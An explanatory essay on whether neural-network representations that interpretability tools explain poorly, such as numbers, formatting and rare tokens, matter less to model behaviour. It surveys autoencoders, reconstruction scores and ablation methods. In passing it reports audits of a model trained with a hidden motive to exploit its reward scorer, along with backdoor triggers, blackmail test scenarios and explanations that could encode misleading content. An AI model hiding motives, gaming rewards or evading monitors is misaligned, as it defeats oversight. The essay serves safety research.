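# Are the representations that are hardest to explain the least consequential?

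## What it means for a representation to be hard to explain, and for it to matter

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers have built tools that translate the internal states of large language models into lists of labelled concepts or into ordinary English. The tools work well on some states and badly on others, and the bad cases often involve numbers, spacing, punctuation and unusual words. Much of this looks trivial, but that does not establish that whatever the tools fail to explain has little effect on the model's behaviour, or that people who check models for safety can ignore it.

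### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. In the sentence "Flight 382 to Ouagadougou leaves at noon.", a common word such as "leaves" is usually one token. "Ouagadougou" is rare enough that most models split it into several tokens, and "382" is one token or three, depending on the model. The full stop is also a token, and so is the line break if one follows.

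The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer, so a model with 40 layers produces 40,000 activations while processing 1,000 tokens. Information flows only forward through the text, so the activation at "Flight" reflects that word and whatever came before it, while the activation at the full stop can contain anything the model has computed about the flight up to that point.

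A representation is information encoded in activations, such as the digit 3, the topic of air travel, or a prediction that a new sentence will start. A single activation holds many representations at once. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models store more features than an activation has dimensions, so the features overlap and nobody can read them one number at a time.

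### Two ways to make an activation readable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. For an activation $x$,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

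The code $f$ has far more entries than $x$, but the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. In one popular variant, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Each entry of $f$ then corresponds to one feature, a direction in activation space, and the activation is described as a weighted sum of these features.

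The features have no names until a person or another model looks at the texts on which each feature is strongest and guesses what they share. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing such features, lists one from Google's open model Gemma 3 12B whose automatic label describes a rare whitespace character. So an SAE can have a feature for the kind of token that is supposed to cause problems.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with a short passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a handful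 of short snippets describing the activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It estimates the vector from the snippets, without access to the activation or the original text.

Training begins with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text fragments, and the two copies learn to go from activation to summary and from summary to activation. After that, every training step runs the whole round trip:

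1. The verbalizer writes descriptions for a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
3. The squared distance between that vector and the original gives the score.
4. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's output closer to the originals, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that scored well.

A penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its original writing style, because text can score well without being readable. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising. Text can also score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation.

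### How much stays unexplained

The usual measure of success for both tools is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ is the version rebuilt from the explanation, $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. The numerator is the reconstruction error, and the denominator is the error from always predicting the mean. If the average error is 1.0 when predicting the mean and 0.3 for the NLA, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 when the NLA does no better than the mean.

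After the imitation stage alone, an NLA usually has an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reach 0.6 to 0.8. Their explanations therefore miss 20 to 40% of the variance, and in practice some part of every activation. More training narrows the gap slowly, because FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

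An average of this kind does not show which tokens the error comes from. *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a 2026 study of how activations persist across a text, tested SAEs on the open model Qwen3-8B and found that in layers 6 to 15, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The activations on those tokens are ten to a hundred times longer than the rest, and the study excludes them before reporting its scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this distortion by scaling all activations to the same length, but an FVE of 0.7 could still mean a moderate loss on every token or a severe loss on a minority of them.

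### The claim

The idea that hard-to-explain representations are unimportant combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the unexplained part of activations falls mostly on numbers, formatting tokens (whitespace, line breaks, punctuation, markup and the markers that structure a chat) and rare tokens. This claim is about explanation difficulty, which is how badly a given tool describes an activation by a stated measure. The second is that what the activations at those tokens encode matters little to the model's behaviour. This claim is about causal importance, which is how much the model's output changes when someone alters or removes a representation.

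For formatting, the first statement has some direct support. The LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* describes running the NLA for Gemma 3 12B on 20,000 random tokens of ordinary text and another 20,000 from chats. In the chat sample, whitespace and punctuation were hard to reconstruct and full words were easy. The post's guess is that if the token is " rhythmic", the model is probably processing something about rhythm, so the word alone reveals most of the activation. A space can occur anywhere, so it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the activation. If that is right, it casts some doubt on the second statement, because the activation at a space would be hard to reconstruct precisely when it carries a lot of information that the token does not reveal.

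### Why it might be true

The best argument for the claim is that the model and the tool used to explain it both learn by reducing an average error. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next token, and for an SAE or an NLA, it is the error in rebuilding activations. Frequent, meaningful content contributes heavily to both averages, so the model learns to use it and the tool learns to describe it. Something that appears once in a million tokens contributes little to either average, so neither learns much about it. On this view, a poor explanation is a fair sign that the model makes little use of the representation.

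There is evidence for the part of this that concerns the tool. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines SAE features that respond to only one token in the first layer of GPT-2, a small model. Of these features, 66.5% responded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Rarer tokens accounted for 27.8%, compared with 52.9% among features that respond to several things, which fits the idea that rare tokens have to share features.

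In the same counts, the thousand most frequent tokens made up only 5.7% of the single-token features. A shortage of training signal may explain why rare tokens are hard, and perhaps long numbers, where each digit is common but the particular combination is rare. It can hardly explain why formatting is hard, because spaces, commas and line breaks are among the most frequent tokens.

The two averages are also only loosely related. A tool is scored on how closely it matches vectors, and the largest component of a vector need not be the one that affects the output most or the one an auditor wants to know about. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B throughout training. Early on, the explanations increasingly revealed a plausible method behind the model's unspoken maths, or the period in which a book was written. They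 later did so less often, while the reconstruction score kept improving. One explanation they offer is that the activations contained this information, but including it in the text improved reconstruction too little for it to stay there.

### Why it might be false

When a tool fails to explain a representation, the failure first of all shows a limit of the tool. Anthropic's researchers ran an exercise in which an AI auditor investigates a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motivation, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the auditor an SAE and an NLA, both trained on generic text. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system, which the NLA did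 reveal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the NLA and no access to the training data found the motivation 12 to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Those success rates are low, but the idea the SAE missed was about as consequential as a representation in that model could be.

Even the choice of layer can affect what an NLA reveals. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the same model mentioned the scoring flaws, but NLAs trained on layers two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar in models trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, an NLA built for layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when they fed it an activation from an earlier layer.

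Researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron that seemed to mix password cracking with the Gospels turned out to add the name "John" in both. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the broader case, as a working hypothesis, that weak tools made an early image model look more tangled than it was, but attributes most of the tangling to the model's architecture.

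Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, so something about those activations resists the method regardless of the SAE's size. The difficulty is therefore stable, but this doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Three meanings of "matters"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "matters", which people use in at least three senses.

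The first is importance on average, over a large body of ordinary text. Researchers usually test it by replacing the model's activations with a tool's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse its next-token predictions get. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time typically reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Engels and colleagues split the SAE error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the activation and a part that it could not, and found that both harmed prediction in proportion to their size. The unexplained remainder as a whole therefore matters, so the claim can hold on average only if the share that falls on numbers, formatting and rare tokens is much less harmful than the rest.

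The second sense is importance for a particular task. The digits in "Flight 382" hardly affect anything across all the text a model might read, but if a traveller asks which flight to board, the answer depends entirely on those digits.

In the worst case, a representation appears at only one token in 100,000 but completely changes what the model does there. Averaging over all tokens shrinks its effect by a factor of 100,000, so it doesn't show up in a summary score. A backdoor works this way, since the model behaves normally until a specific trigger appears in its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may be unable to put such a trigger into words even where other methods can detect it. The representation would then be close to impossible for a verbalizer to explain, yet decisive when it occurs. They present this as speculation and say it has not been an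 obstacle in their own audits so far.

An auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour mostly cares about the second and third senses. Evidence about averages is the easiest kind to collect, but it is only weakly relevant to those two senses.

### Why auditors cannot simply explain everything

Demand for tools that read activations is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

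But explanations take a lot of compute to generate. The NLAs in the May 2026 paper generate about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, so explaining one layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call full coverage impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens of transcript. The verbalizers they released for open models write shorter explanations, about 130 tokens per activation according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, who wrote that paper, still judge it impractical to explain every position during live monitoring.

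Auditors have to skip some tokens, and the obvious candidates are those that yield the worst explanations. Auditors have already missed evidence by skipping tokens. To estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a scenario as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's output did. The model's stated suspicion that it was being tested took up a short passage in a response several thousand tokens long, and the random sample apparently tended to miss it.

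## How to measure explanation difficulty and causal importance

Testing the claim that hard-to-explain activations are unimportant requires measuring both difficulty and importance. Three methods of scoring explanations are common, and a tool can do well on one while failing another. Importance is easier to define, since every method changes something inside the model and records the effect on the output. But the result depends on what replaces the original value and which part of the output is measured.

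### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is the most convenient measure of difficulty. It needs no human or AI judge and can be computed for every activation, so one can compare the error at a comma with the error at a noun. But it compares only the original and reconstructed vectors and ignores the meaning of the text used for the reconstruction.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how much this leaves out. The researchers trained one NLA using Claude's usual summaries and another using false statements related to each passage, which they told Claude to write. Given an advert for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages.

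After the imitation stage, the NLA with the false start had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked each claim in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new passages. It still found only 0.7% of the claims plausible for the NLA with the false start. For the normal NLA, it found 7.6% plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

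False text probably works so well for two reasons. Claude kept quoting the last word of each passage correctly even when everything else was wrong, and the last word accounts for much of the score, since an NLA that started from descriptions of the passage's ending alone reached 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode. Training does remove text that carries no information. When the researchers ended every starting explanation with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Training does not put the same pressure on false statements that vary usefully from one passage to the next.

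Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from an explanation. Suppose every explanation is rewritten in a fixed code that, for example, swaps "dog" for "recipe", and the reconstructor undoes the code first. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the words at face value now learns the wrong things.

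More training does not seem to fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked an index of unsupported claims and writing defects. The index rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, so the increase may depend on the model or the training recipe.

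The score can also fail to reward information that is true. Lek and colleagues give an example with four possible activations, each of length one, pointing up, down, left and right with equal probability. An explanation that narrows them down to "left or right" is clearly informative. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector, and for vectors of length one the lowest average error it can reach is

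$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The lowest possible error is 2 with the explanation and 2 without it.

SAEs have a similar problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an SAE recovered. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

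Finally, NLA training scales every activation to length one, so an activation and a copy ten times as long count as identical. Length matters inside the model, because the same update from a layer changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* describes rare, extremely long activations, and the score doesn't measure the length that makes them unusual.

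### Automated interpretability scores

The usual test of an SAE feature's label is whether it predicts when the feature fires. A language model acting as judge gets the label and makes predictions about passages that played no part in writing it. The variants that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare differ in what the judge has to do:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
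- In detection, the judge picks out the passages on which the feature fires.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.
- In purity, the judge marks which passages contain the concept, and the score shows whether the feature is strongest on those.

If such scores measured how well people understand what a model has learned, they should fall sharply for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained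 and randomised versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control in which the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did score lower than the trained ones, so the test is of some use there.

This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models respond mostly to one or a few tokens, while features from trained models respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A label such as "fires on the word *rhythm*" is easy to write and to make predictions from, so the score may only reflect whether a feature is simple or abstract. Ranking features by this measure will therefore put single-word features at the easy end and abstract ones at the hard end, regardless of their effect on the output.

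Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on the SAE instead of the model. They trained it with some of its parts held at or near random values. The score fell only from 0.90 for normal SAEs to 0.87. Some measures do pass such checks. For SAEs trained on an image model, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that scores based on matching features to human-annotated concepts fell sharply when the SAE was untrained or the activations were random. These scores can only be used where the concepts have already been annotated.

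The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on a small Pythia model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features from one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features stayed fairly stable, so researchers can compare large groups of features, but a list of the hardest individual features from a single run is unreliable. Noise on this scale would also weaken any measured correlation between explanation difficulty and causal importance.

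### Checking the claims

The most direct test of an explanation in English is to split it into claims and check them against the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their Opus 4.6 NLA, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. About 64% of claims about themes passed this check, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

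The explanations are more informative than this suggests. A judge who saw only the explanation could answer multiple-choice questions about the original text with 79 to 86% accuracy, and could pick out the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA that Lek and colleagues had retrained correctly described the sentence as revealing someone's real name, but gave three different invented names. Explanations like this, which get the kind of content right but the particulars wrong, score low on claim accuracy. The metric may also penalise a correct claim about what the model will write next, since the preceding text doesn't support it.

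In other cases the measure is too lenient, because a vague claim is rarely false. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims to NLA training. When they applied it from the start, the explanations became vague and hedged, so they limited the reward to a short phase at the end. A tougher test is whether the explanation can rule out something specific. Denamganaï had an AI write a true summary of a conversation, then create false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge had to rank the summaries using only the NLA's explanation. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a judge given shuffled explanations and 100% was a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92 to 100% when it could read the conversation itself.

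A true claim can also be a lucky guess that isn't based on the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for this by reversing one claim, rebuilding the activation from the altered text, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim wasn't contributing to it. But the reconstruction sometimes depended on a false claim, so claims still need to be compared with the text. Claims about what the model is planning or why it gave an answer are even harder to check, because there is usually no text to compare them with.

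Reconstruction error per activation is a reasonable starting point for comparing types of token, since it shows how much of the vector the explanation captured. It should come with a test of whether a reader can recover a specific fact from the explanation, such as which number appeared in the text.

### Why an explanation fails

Suppose the NLA's description of an activation just after "Flight 382" never mentions the number. The number may not be in that activation. It may be there, but the NLA is too weak to extract it or wasn't rewarded for doing so. Or the model may store the number in a form that the NLA has no words for. These cases need different remedies, and we can't distinguish them with any of the scores above.

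Researchers usually test for absent information with a linear probe. They collect activations from many texts for which they know the answer, train a simple classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds, the information is probably there. They should also probe a randomised model for comparison, because probes can succeed on those too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a probe predicting whether film reviews are positive from the activations of a completely random network. A failed probe proves less, since the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

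Two studies of misleading hints show why this test matters. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark next to a wrong answer, and tested whether NLA explanations revealed if the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and also trained a probe. The probe detected the hint's causal role in the activations, while the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. The models and set-up differ, so this doesn't refute Bazzani and Mossing, but it shows that a plateau in an NLA's performance is weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

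When a probe finds a fact that the explanation omits, the next step is to try another tool on the same activation. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs got better at revealing secret words and artificially injected concepts for most of training, which suggests that those NLAs hadn't finished learning. If information appears early in training and then fades, as the period of a book did, that suggests a problem with the training objective instead. One can also use an activation oracle, which is a model trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations, or the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one and lists the tokens it would predict. In the hint experiment, neither did much better than the NLA.

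The hardest thing to show is that no words exist for something. A good test would be to write the missing fact into the explanation by hand and pass the result to the reconstructor. If the rebuilt vector moves towards the original in the direction that the probe uses, suitable words exist and the verbalizer did not produce them. If no wording helps, even though the probe can detect the fact and changing it affects the output, this NLA's language may be unable to express the fact. Another possible explanation is that the reconstructor was never trained on that kind of sentence.

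### Ablation and patching

Importance is a question about cause and effect, so measuring it means intervening. The basic ablation experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the probabilities $p$ that it gives to each possible next token.
2. Run it again, but at one token and one layer overwrite the activation, or the part of it that encodes the representation of interest.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, record the new probabilities $p'$ and compare the two.

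The usual comparison is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

which is zero if nothing changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. To remove a single representation that lies along a direction $u$ of length one, one can replace the amount of $u$ in the activation with its average amount and leave everything else alone:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + (u \cdot \bar{h})\,u$$

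The choice of replacement value has a large effect on the result. Zero, for example, may be a value that the later layers have never received. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate two kinds of damage: the model loses the information, and it also has to work with an activation unlike any it normally produces. They overwrote a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, an open model that normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 50% with its mean, 48% with zero, and between 18 and 27% with values taken from random inputs. But in another model, with 90% of neurons overwritten, values from random tokens did the least damage by one of the two measures.

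This is a particular risk for the tokens in question. If an activation is far from the average, replacing it with the average is a large change, which alone may make the token look important. A result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of replacement.

Patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement from another real run. To test whether the activation after "Flight 382" carries the number, researchers can run the model on the same sentence with "Flight 517", copy that activation into the first run and check whether the model now answers 517. A change to a specific predicted answer is much less likely to happen by accident than a general drop in performance. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, the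 answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Patching in a rebuilt activation can also test an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of this on a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words in the NLA's explanation, then rebuilt the activation separately from the original and edited explanations. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the original activation changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

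The failed replacement doesn't show that the plan was unimportant, since the other intervention worked at the same token and layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be badly reconstructed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that patching can also make a dormant representation look important, because replacing part of an activation sometimes switches on a pathway that the model wasn't using.

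### Estimating the effect with gradients

Each patch needs its own run of the model, which gets expensive over thousands of tokens. Gradients give a cheaper estimate. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient $g$ lists how fast a chosen logit changes as each entry of the activation changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives $g$ for every activation in the text. If an explanation rebuilds $h$ as $\hat{h}$, the error is $e = \hat{h} - h$, and for small errors the logit changes by approximately

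$$\Delta z \approx g \cdot e$$

An example with two dimensions shows how this can differ from reconstruction error. Let the activation be $h = (10, 1)$ and the gradient $g = (0.01, 2)$, so the logit barely depends on the large first entry and depends strongly on the small second one. Compare two reconstructions:

| Rebuilt activation | Error $e$ | Squared error | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
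| $(8, 1)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | 4 | −0.02 |
| $(10, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ | 1 | −2 |

The second reconstruction has a quarter of the squared error and a hundred times the effect. Training a tool to reduce squared error will favor this reconstruction.

Scaling all vectors to length one, as NLA training does, reverses that preference here. Shrinking the first entry from 10 to 8 mostly changes the vector's length and barely changes its direction, so after scaling the squared errors are about 0.0006 for $(8, 1)$ and 0.01 for $(10, 0)$. The reversal is a coincidence, because neither version of the score depends on the gradient $g$. If the gradient were $(2, 0.01)$, the scaled score would still rank $(8, 1)$ above $(10, 0)$, even though $(8, 1)$ would change the logit by 4 and $(10, 0)$ would change it by 0.01.

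A single logit is the right target when an auditor has one particular answer in mind. For the effect on the whole output, the corresponding formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e, \qquad F = J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\right) J$$

The matrix $J$ holds the gradients of all the logits, so $Je$ gives the change that the error causes in each logit. The bracketed matrix is the Fisher information of the output, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the logits, and $F$ is the same quantity expressed in terms of the activation. The expression is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when $e = 0$.

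Suppose the model in the example assigns probability one half to each of two tokens, and the error affects only the first token's logit. The formula then becomes $\tfrac{1}{8}(\Delta z)^2$, which gives 0.00005 for the reconstruction $(8, 1)$ and 0.5 for $(10, 0)$, a ratio of 10,000. The second figure is slightly too high because the formula is accurate only for small logit changes, and here the change is 2. The true divergence is 0.43, and the token's probability falls from 50% to 12%.

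*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested the approximation on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment pushed activations in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely followed the observed one. But reconstruction errors are not random directions, and an NLA's are often large. The formula is useful for scanning a whole text, but one should confirm the interesting cases by patching.

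In the same experiments, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 of the activations' several thousand dimensions, about 1%. An error in a random direction is therefore mostly harmless, even when it is much larger than a harmful error in a sensitive direction. The sensitive directions also change with context, so there is no fixed set of directions that is safe to ignore.

### Where importance can hide

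Everything so far concerns the next token, and that can be the wrong place to look. After "Flight 382", the next word is probably "to" or "from" whatever the number is, so erasing the digits would do its damage only later, when the model has to recall them. Later positions read from earlier ones, so an honest measure has to add up the effects over them:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, p'_t\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t=0}^{T} e^{\top} F_t\, e$$

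Here $F_t$ measures the sensitivity of the prediction $t$ positions later. Shafran and Geva summed over nine positions because the total hardly grew after that for most of their concepts. Those concepts, such as expressions of trust or geographic locations, tend to affect the next few words. For a number that the model needs only when someone asks for it, the sum has to extend to the question. Both runs should also use the same fixed text. If each run writes its own continuation, one different word early on can change everything after it, and the comparison then also measures that chance divergence.

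The context of the test can also conceal an effect. Shafran and Geva break down the influence of a direction on a concept, such as refusing a request, into three factors that multiply together:

- how strongly the direction moves the logits at all;
- how much probability the concept's tokens have available to gain or lose in this context;
- how well the movement lines up with those tokens rather than others.

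If either of the first two was low, the effect shrank by 84 to 95%. A poor match in the third could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept suppressed that concept. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had already been among the most likely 2.5%. A representation that favours sabotage will look harmless if the test text is a cake recipe, because no word connected with sabotage has a real chance of coming next. The test therefore has to use situations in which the behaviour could plausibly occur.

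Using a probe to decide what to remove can also mislead. A probe finds a direction from which a concept can be read, but the model may use a different one. If ablating the probe's direction has no effect, the model may still be using the concept through another direction. The simplest alternative is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. In Shafran and Geva's tests, directions found this way had 26% more influence on the output than those from probes.

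Redundancy is the hardest of these problems. Models often carry the same information along several routes, and when researchers remove one, another can take over. This is called the hydra effect. Suppose an output equals the larger of two copies of a number, both equal to 1. Removing either copy leaves the output at 1, so each looks unimportant when tested alone, but removing both takes the output to 0. Gradients can also miss a copy's importance, because when the copies differ, a slight change to the smaller one has no effect on the output.

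A large effect is better evidence of importance than a small effect is of unimportance. If ablating the activation at a digit does nothing, the activation at the full stop ending the sentence may hold a copy of the same information. Researchers can remove suspected copies together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Just 100 activations form 4,950 pairs, so in practice researchers can test only the groups they have some reason to suspect.

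## Do hard and unimportant go together across a whole model?

If hard-to-explain representations were unimportant, easy-to-explain ones should have larger effects on a model's output. Several studies have compared proxies for explanation difficulty and causal importance, mostly for SAE features, and found a weak link or none. Comparisons of SAE features leave out any representation the SAE missed, because it has no feature to score. Separate research on reconstruction error covers what SAEs miss.

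### Do easier features have larger effects?

The broadest comparison is by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They measured interpretability with a detection score. To measure usefulness, they steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it answered ordinary instructions, and a judge rated whether the answer expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

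They compared every pair of SAEs using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and $D$ counts the pairs in which it steers worse. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE therefore won about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. This gives the claim some support, most of it from very sparse SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 among those with about 50 active features per token, and indistinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more.

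The study also reports that the link disappears for the features that steer best. For each SAE, the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its top predictions. This selection at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero. But an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, which would lower the correlation even if the interpretable SAEs still steered best after selection.

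A more basic limit is that each data point is an average over 100 features from one SAE. We can't infer from a weak correlation between SAEs whether the clearest features within one SAE have the largest effects. Steering also measures the effect of amplifying a feature, which may differ from what the feature does when left alone.

Individual features can be very clear and still have little effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". It examined ten SAE features that each respond to one name as the answer, which makes them about as easy to label as features can be. In sentences where a feature's name was the answer, ablating that feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on average. It had almost no effect on other sentences. Ablating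 the five most selective features together reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The overall drop is small partly because each feature responds to only one name. The ablation also covered only the last token, so the model could still have used copies elsewhere.

### Why a clear feature can do little

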